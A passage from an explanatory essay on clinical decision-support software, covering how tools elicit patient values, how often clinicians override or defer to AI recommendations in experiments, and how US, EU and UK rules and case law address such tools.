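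The effects of these tools can be modest, as a trial of the programme P3P found. A man with early prostate cancer enters his preferences into P3P before seeing his doctor, who receives a summary to use in the consultation. Donna Berry and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial of 494 men, published in 2013. On scales from 0 to 100, P3P reduced the men's uncertainty and their confusion about their own values by about 3.6 points each. Both scales measure how the men felt about the decision, and a man can feel certain about a treatment that doesn't suit him or remain uncertain because two good options are close.

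Decision aids in general have stronger support. Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 trials for the research network Cochrane in 2024 and found that patients who used an aid were about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. But the aids also explained the options and their risks, so much of the improvement may come from better information. An earlier review that van Til and colleagues cite does suggest that patients' choices match their values better when an exercise asks them to state those values than when they are simply encouraged to think. In that review, the best results came from exercises that measured preferences in numbers and then showed how they fitted the real options.

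This is consistent with Basu and Meltzer's estimate, which concerned what doctors could achieve with perfect knowledge of their patients' values. The trials measure what patients gain from the imperfect questions researchers have written so far, often in settings where doctors were already asking patients about their values.

### When preferences are unsettled

Many patients do not yet have weights to give a program. Someone who learned an hour ago that she has cancer may never have considered how much fatigue she would accept for extra months of life. Bundorf and Polyakova argue that clinicians help patients form their preferences as well as report them, and that AI will therefore complement many doctors rather than replace them. On this view, a questionnaire in the waiting room comes too early. A tool can partly meet the objection by treating the first answers as a draft. If the patient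 is dismayed to see that her weights put surgery first, that is useful information, and she should change the weights.

A tool that asks a patient what she wants is also responsible for how it describes the options, because the description can alter her answer. In a 1982 study, Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked people to choose between surgery and radiotherapy for lung cancer. When the results were given as chances of survival, 18% chose radiotherapy, compared with 44% when the same results were given as chances of death. Surgery killed some patients at once, and "10% die" sounds worse than "90% survive". Hassan and colleagues report a milder form of the problem with RealRisks, a website for women at risk of breast cancer. Some users felt it put too much emphasis on preventive drugs. A tool can describe every result in both positive and negative terms and repeat an important question in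 different words. If the patient's choice changes with the wording, the tool should show her and her doctor that her preference is uncertain instead of averaging the two answers.

Preferences can also change for good reasons. Zhong and Wang describe a student with epilepsy who lives in a city and cares more about a clear head than about driving, so he accepts a higher risk of seizures to avoid drowsiness. When he moves to the suburbs and needs a car, he wants the stronger drug. A program that still used his original weights would now give him bad advice, so it needs to collect his preferences again whenever he faces a new decision. A patient can switch pills if his preferences change, but before an irreversible operation, it makes sense to ask about them on two separate days.

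This questioning takes effort. One clinician in Hassan and colleagues' review doubted that more than 15% or 20% of his patients could access a computer-based aid for bowel cancer screening, and thought very few would complete it properly. If the patients who finish are confident and well educated, a value-flexible tool may widen the gap between their care and everyone else's. But the burden need not be large. Stacey and colleagues found that aids used during a consultation lengthened it by only about a minute and a half. As with treatment thresholds, a clinic can also limit its questions to patients whose answers could change the recommendation, and a nurse can ask them aloud.

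### Values that patients won't trade

Some patients won't accept certain treatments, whatever the medical benefit. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses blood transfusions is ruling them out rather than rating them as very unpleasant. A weighted sum has to give a transfusion a finite penalty, which a large enough medical benefit will always outweigh. If the program subtracts 50 points for a transfusion, an operation that needs one will still rank first if it scores 60 points more than the alternatives before the penalty. Raising the penalty to 1,000 points gives the right ranking but makes the scale meaningless, and the same patient's feelings about pain or travel would barely register beside it.

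Developers can solve this by asking about limits before weights. The program removes every option that the patient rules out and ranks the rest by the trade-offs she accepts. This also works for the patient who wanted at least 4 for both length of life and comfort, since only the moderate treatment would remain. But people sometimes state a limit before they know what they would give up by keeping it. A man may say that he would never accept a colostomy, a surgical opening through which the bowel empties into a bag, and change his mind when he learns that the alternative is death within months. The program can show him the best option that his limit excludes and ask whether he still wants to exclude it. A Jehovah's Witness may see the best option she has excluded and still refuse it, and the tool should then leave her ranking unchanged.

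## How clinicians weigh a recommendation against their own judgement

Few of the tools described so far ask patients what they value, so clinicians usually have to notice when the advice doesn't suit a patient. They already reject much of the advice software gives them. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. It argues that an override is useful information because an expert has compared two actions for a real patient and picked one, though many people see such figures as evidence of bad alerts and overworked staff. Developers could train on these choices much as they train language models on raters' rankings. But clinicians override tools for different reasons, and a developer who doesn't know the reason may misinterpret the choice.

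### Three reasons to override a tool

Suppose a program recommends an anticoagulant for a man with atrial fibrillation, and his doctor decides against it. The program may lack a fact, such as his treatment for a bleeding ulcer at another hospital last week, which his record doesn't mention. Its prediction may be wrong for him. It puts his yearly risk of a stroke at 4%, but the doctor, who has known him for years, thinks 1% is closer. Or he and his doctor may accept all the program's risk estimates, but its utility weights don't match his values because they give too little weight to avoiding a serious bleed.

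The doctor can supply the missing fact by entering the ulcer and running the program again. Anyone with enough records can test the disagreement about stroke risk by checking how many similar men later had strokes. Only the patient can settle the disagreement about bleeding. If a developer trained the program on these overrides without the reasons for them, it would recommend anticoagulants less often for all men with similar records, including those who have no ulcer, whose risk really is 4%, and who fear strokes more than bleeds.

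### Clinical and statistical prediction

When a doctor overrides a tool because its prediction seems wrong, the evidence mostly favours the tool. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and simple formulas predicted the same events, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a psychiatric patient would recover. The formulas did at least as well in almost every study. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found formulas about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians in 6% to 16%. Clinicians did relatively worse when they had information from an interview, even though an interview might be expected to reveal something the formula lacked.

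Even a modest difference in accuracy matters when the tool and the doctor disagree. Suppose each predicts whether 100 patients will return to hospital, and the tool is right for 75 of them and the doctor for 68. If their predictions differ for 25 patients, the tool is right for 16 of those and the doctor for nine. A doctor who overrode the tool every time they disagreed would correct nine of its errors and introduce 16 new ones.

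Meehl thought people should ignore a formula's prediction when they know a decisive fact that it leaves out. For example, a formula might predict that a man will go to the cinema on Friday when he has just broken his leg. A bleeding ulcer that a clinical tool doesn't account for is the same kind of fact. But in 1989 Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned that clinicians who are free to make exceptions tend to make too many.

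This pattern may also occur when physicians use language models for diagnosis. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, and half of the physicians had access to a language model. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. At least on these cases, the physicians with access would have scored higher if they had deferred to the model more.

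The evidence favours a tool less when its data include few similar patients. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* tested a program on the records of 6,928 patients with sepsis. Overall, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the doctors' own decisions. Among patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, the program's estimated value fell significantly, to below the doctors', but the estimates were too uncertain to show that the doctors were better. The estimates came from importance sampling and have the weaknesses already described, but they give a doctor some reason to trust the tool less in an unusual case.

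None of this evidence counts against an override based on the patient's values. Grove's studies compared predictions with what later happened, which can't establish how many bleeds a patient should risk to avoid a stroke. The patient in the earlier example, with a 10% risk and a treatment threshold of 16.7%, could accept the 10% estimate and still decline treatment. But the override is based on her values only if the doctor has asked her about them. A doctor who assumes she would refuse is predicting her choice, and Meehl's findings give no reason to expect that prediction to be especially good.

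### Early experiments on antidepressants and sepsis

In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation that supposedly came from a machine-learning program. One in three recommendations was wrong. Five specialists had scored every drug for every patient, with 1 for a best choice and 0 for a poor one.

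The clinicians scored an average of 0.357 without advice, 0.384 with correct advice and 0.299 with wrong advice. Only the drop with wrong advice was statistically significant. They would have scored 0.667 if they had always taken the top recommendation, so they ignored most of the good advice, but the bad advice still lowered their scores somewhat. Clinicians who knew nothing about machine learning followed the recommendation 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who called themselves extremely familiar with it.

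*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 86 intensive care doctors were each given 16 written sepsis cases. Doctors who saw doses suggested by the AI Clinician prescribed fluid at rates that differed on average by 90 ml an hour from those of doctors without advice. When they saw other doctors' prescriptions instead, the difference was 70 ml an hour and not statistically significant. Because nobody knows the right dose, the experiment measured how much the advice changed prescriptions but could not show whether patients would have benefited.

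### How often clinicians defer

More recent experiments test whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor prescribed for six patients with sepsis, then saw a dose that supposedly came from an AI system. For two of the six patients, the suggested dose was dangerously high or low.

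The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92% for unsafe advice also counts cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion. Junior doctors did this much more often, which may have protected their patients. Overall, the doctors changed their prescriptions in 46% of the trials after seeing the advice. Festor and colleagues chose extreme doses that most specialists would recognise as wrong, and they acknowledge that this may make doctors look better at catching errors than they are.

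Because the sepsis program did badly in complex cases, its makers could use it to test weaker, more realistic errors. In late 2025 they recruited 228 American critical care physicians and gave each of them up to six complex cases, for which a panel of five specialists had already rated every possible treatment. The physicians saw advice in one of three forms, and each also decided one case without advice.

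| Advice shown | Chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

The single recommendation led to significantly better choices than the list of options to avoid, but no form of advice was significantly better than none. Surprisingly, advice this poor did not measurably worsen physicians' choices. Physicians who saw a poor recommendation often chose a similar treatment, for example accepting the proposed fluids but changing the vasopressor. Physicians still chose the exact treatment recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% without advice, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones.

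Other recent studies found that clinicians deferred more. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study made up mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI. Expertise helps clinicians resist wrong recommendations, but not reliably. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions attributed to AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced.

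Training and experience of a tool's errors may also fail to stop physicians from following wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician, among 44 physicians who could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, those who received suggestions with planted errors had significantly lower diagnostic scores. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, a program wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians watched patients recover at the same rate whatever their label, yet kept treating the "sensitive" ones more often. They did so even in a second experiment where the treatment had no effect.

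Clinicians can also err by rejecting good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, examiners disregarded correct advice in nearly 16% of cases. Some AI assistance does improve decisions. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, a trial with 92 physicians, those who used the model scored higher on questions about managing patients than those who had only conventional resources.

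It is unclear how much of this applies to ordinary practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which the model's assessments had no detectable effect on physicians' notes or treatment plans, though they could have influenced physicians in ways the notes didn't record. Ayorinde, Mensah and colleagues (2024), in *Health Care Professionals’ Experience of Using AI*, reviewed 25 studies of clinicians who used AI at work. Some of these clinicians felt it only confirmed what they already thought. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, critical care clinicians objected to AI advice on routine decisions and found it more useful when they already saw several reasonable options, which is also when a patient's values are most likely to matter.

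How often clinicians defer to a tool therefore depends on how obvious any error is, who receives the advice and how the tool presents it.

### Whether explanations help

Explanations can make it harder for clinicians to recognise bad advice, although developers often hope they will help. In an experiment by Jacobs and colleagues, clinicians scored lowest, at 0.262, when wrong advice came with a list of the patient characteristics behind it, a common kind of explanation. Nagendran and colleagues found that a similar list changed prescriptions no more than the bare recommendation did, and that doctors who called the explanations useful were no more likely to follow them. In the simulated ward, eye-tracking glasses showed that doctors looked longer at the AI screen when a dose was unsafe, but no longer at the explanations on it.

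The format of a recommendation can influence clinicians more than the reasoning given for it. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology study, physicians followed a model's wrong diagnosis 63% to 80% of the time when it came at the top of a list of possible diagnoses. They followed it 25% to 31% of the time when it came as a standard answer, and about 30% of the time when it came with step-by-step reasoning. Perhaps a list makes the answer look exhaustive.

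Such explanations also cover only the facts and the prediction. A doctor who learns that a recommendation was based mainly on blood pressure and lactate still doesn't know whether the program counts a year on a ventilator as equal to a year at home.

None of these experiments measured whether clinicians' decisions matched what the patient wanted. The right answer usually came from specialists or a known diagnosis, and most of the patients were hypothetical. A physician who chose a lower-rated sepsis treatment because the patient had refused a stronger one would have scored lower. Basu varied patients' stated values, but tested only language models, not clinicians. We can therefore learn something from these experiments about how clinicians override predictions, but almost nothing about whether they protect patients from a tool's values.

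### What patients expect doctors to do

Some patients doubt that clinicians will weigh a tool's recommendation against their own judgement. In *Patient Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence–Supported Shared Decision-Making in UK Primary Care*, Spurway, Flanagan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people with several long-term conditions about a mock-up that compared antidepressants for a fictional patient. A 71-year-old man asked whether the doctor would be under pressure "to conform to the given algorithm". He also feared that doctors would stop considering a patient's social and psychological circumstances. Another man wondered whether the purpose was to improve care or to save the NHS money.

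Others welcomed the idea. One woman thought the display could remind a doctor about a patient's kidneys, and some participants were happy to leave minor decisions to the doctor anyway. The interviews took place in early 2024 and used a static document, so participants described what they expected rather than what they had experienced. People who agreed to two long interviews may also be unusually interested in the subject.

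In experiments, doctors move towards a recommendation but rarely adopt it in full, which partly supports these fears. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* notes that several writers use "AI paternalism" for the wider danger that clinicians may feel compelled to follow a program that seems to draw on more knowledge than they have. A patient who disagrees then has to challenge both the doctor's judgement and the program's recommendation.

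### Doctors' judgement and patients' judgement

A doctor who overrides the program may still misjudge what the patient values. *Stop the Silent Misdiagnosis* (Albert Mulley, Chris Trimble and Glyn Elwyn, 2012) cites research on women with breast cancer. Doctors thought 71% of patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. A doctor who overrode a recommendation for mastectomy on that assumption would often be wrong about the patient's priorities, though he would probably believe he was respecting them.

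Patients sometimes want more aggressive treatment than their physicians would choose. P. J. Devereaux and colleagues (2001) asked 63 physicians and 61 people at high risk of atrial fibrillation how much bleeding they would accept to prevent strokes with warfarin, an anticoagulant. On average, the physicians would accept about 10 extra bleeds per 100 patients over two years, and the potential patients about 17. If a tool recommended warfarin where it would cause 14 extra bleeds, the average physician would override a recommendation that the average patient would want to follow. Physicians may feel more responsible for a bleed caused by a drug they prescribed than for a stroke they failed to prevent. But the man in the earlier example feared bleeding more than most people do, and his doctor could learn that only from him.

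Doctors also choose differently for themselves than for patients. Peter Ubel and colleagues (2011) described two operations for colon cancer to American physicians. One killed fewer patients but left some survivors with lasting problems, such as a colostomy or chronic diarrhoea. Of the physicians who imagined being the patient, 38% chose the operation with more deaths, compared with 25% of those advising someone else. Perhaps the advisers thought patients care more about survival than doctors do, or perhaps they feared blame for a death. They could not learn what a particular patient wanted from either consideration, or from asking a colleague, given how often the physicians in VALUEPRISM disagreed.

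Prochaska and Alfandre (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, ethics, and hospital medicine*, argue that it can be right to give a life-sustaining treatment to one patient and withhold it from another in identical medical circumstances, because the two want different things. That seems correct, and it sets a demanding standard for overriding a recommendation. A clinician's judgement that a patient should not have the recommended treatment is not enough unless it takes account of what the patient has said.

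### The doctor's duty to other patients

Some doctors also override or follow tools for the sake of people other than the patient. Norman Levinsky argued in *The Doctor's Master* (1984) that a doctor must do everything that may benefit the patient, regardless of the cost to society. He held that society may limit what it pays for, but should not ask doctors to enforce the limit when treating individual patients. On this view, a patient can trust medical advice only if nobody else's interests have influenced it.

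The opposing view is that a doctor's decisions use up money, beds and effective antibiotics that other patients need, whether or not the doctor considers those patients. The Physician Charter, which American and European medical organisations published in 2002, commits doctors both to the welfare of each patient and to the fair distribution of finite resources. Ubel has argued that doctors cannot avoid some rationing, because no general rule can cover every case in which a small benefit comes at a large cost.

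American doctors seem to want both to put their own patients first and to limit care that does little good. In a survey of 2,556 physicians by Jon Tilburt and colleagues (2013), 78% agreed that they should be devoted solely to their individual patients' best interests, even if that was expensive, and 79% said that doctors should follow guidelines that discourage care of marginal benefit. But 85% disagreed that doctors should sometimes deny a beneficial but costly service because other patients need the resources more.

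Levinsky's position is stronger where savings leave the health system. The philosopher Norman Daniels pointed out in 1986 that a British doctor who declines to give an expensive treatment can reasonably expect the money to help other NHS patients, since the service has a fixed budget. An American doctor usually cannot expect this, because the savings may go to an insurer's shareholders. Levinsky's position is weaker for antibiotics, where overuse harms future patients in any country.

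Where sparing resources does help other patients, there is still the question of who should decide. A doctor can recognise that a scan would be pointless for a particular patient, which a national rule would not account for. But doctors who ration case by case may favour patients who are articulate, persistent or similar to themselves, a risk that also arises with transplant exceptions. It is probably better for the health service to set the limit openly and for doctors to tell patients when that limit is the reason for a refusal.

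### What the rules require

The main American, European and British rules do not require a tool to show doctors or patients exactly what it is maximising. The EU comes closest by requiring developers to document it for regulators.

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Among other conditions, the software must support health professionals and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software's advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients directly.

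The FDA's 2022 guidance generally treated software that gave one specific recommendation, instead of a list of options, as a device. In its January 2026 revision, the agency said it does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that gives one recommendation for a preference-sensitive decision should not qualify, because more than one option is appropriate. But a developer who considers only survival may conclude that just one option is appropriate, even when a patient would consider another acceptable.

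The experiments offer little evidence that a list alone protects a doctor's judgement. Physicians did no better with options in the sepsis study, and they deferred more to a list in the radiology study. A list could still help a patient by showing that there is a choice. For independent review, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's logic, data, testing and limits. It does not specifically ask for utility weights or the reasons for a threshold, and its guidance is not binding.

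Since January 2025, separate federal rules for certified electronic health records have required predictive tools supplied with the record system to come with 31 items of information, including the intended use, the training data and the test results. One item is a description of the "value" the tool produces, meaning its output, such as a risk score. A hospital could learn from this that a program predicts cost instead of illness, which would have been useful in the case that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. The developer need not disclose how bad it considered an unnecessary treatment. In December 2025 the government proposed removing these disclosure requirements, so hospitals need to check whether they still apply before relying on them.

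The EU's AI Act classes emergency triage systems as high-risk, along with AI in medical devices that need outside assessment. Article 14 requires developers to design such systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely on a machine too readily) and override the output. The Act also requires technical documentation that states "what the system is designed to optimise for". Regulators can demand this documentation, but the Act doesn't give doctors or patients a general right to see it. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on a triage system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That explanation might not include the system's objective.

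These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 for uses such as triage and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, including medical devices.

British law on consent starts from the patient rather than the software. Nadine Montgomery, a small woman with diabetes, was expecting a large baby. A vaginal birth carried a 9% to 10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, and a much smaller risk of grave injury. Her obstetrician didn't tell her about the shoulder risk, partly because she thought that women who knew would ask for a caesarean and that this was not in their interests. The shoulders did get stuck, and the boy was born with severe disabilities.

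In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that an obstetrician should have told her patient, Montgomery, about a material risk. Doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of such risks and of reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably attach significance to it, or if the doctor knows or should know that this patient would. The obstetrician had forecast the risk accurately enough, but she was wrong to decide on Montgomery's behalf how much it mattered.

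The judgment doesn't mention AI, and it doesn't oblige doctors to disclose every tool they consult. Prochaska and Alfandre observe that American hospitals likewise don't need patients' consent to use decision support. Still, if a British patient's doctor knew that she cared more about staying at home than about survival, she could argue that a recommendation based only on survival misled her about the alternatives. Her case would be stronger if the doctor never described the gentler option than if the doctor described it fully but didn't mention the software.

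The Supreme Court narrowed that argument in *McCulloch v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Doctors need only discuss the alternatives they consider clinically reasonable, provided a responsible body of medical opinion supports that view. If a program leaves an option off its list and many doctors come to see the omission as normal, a patient who would have chosen that option may never hear of it and may have no legal claim.
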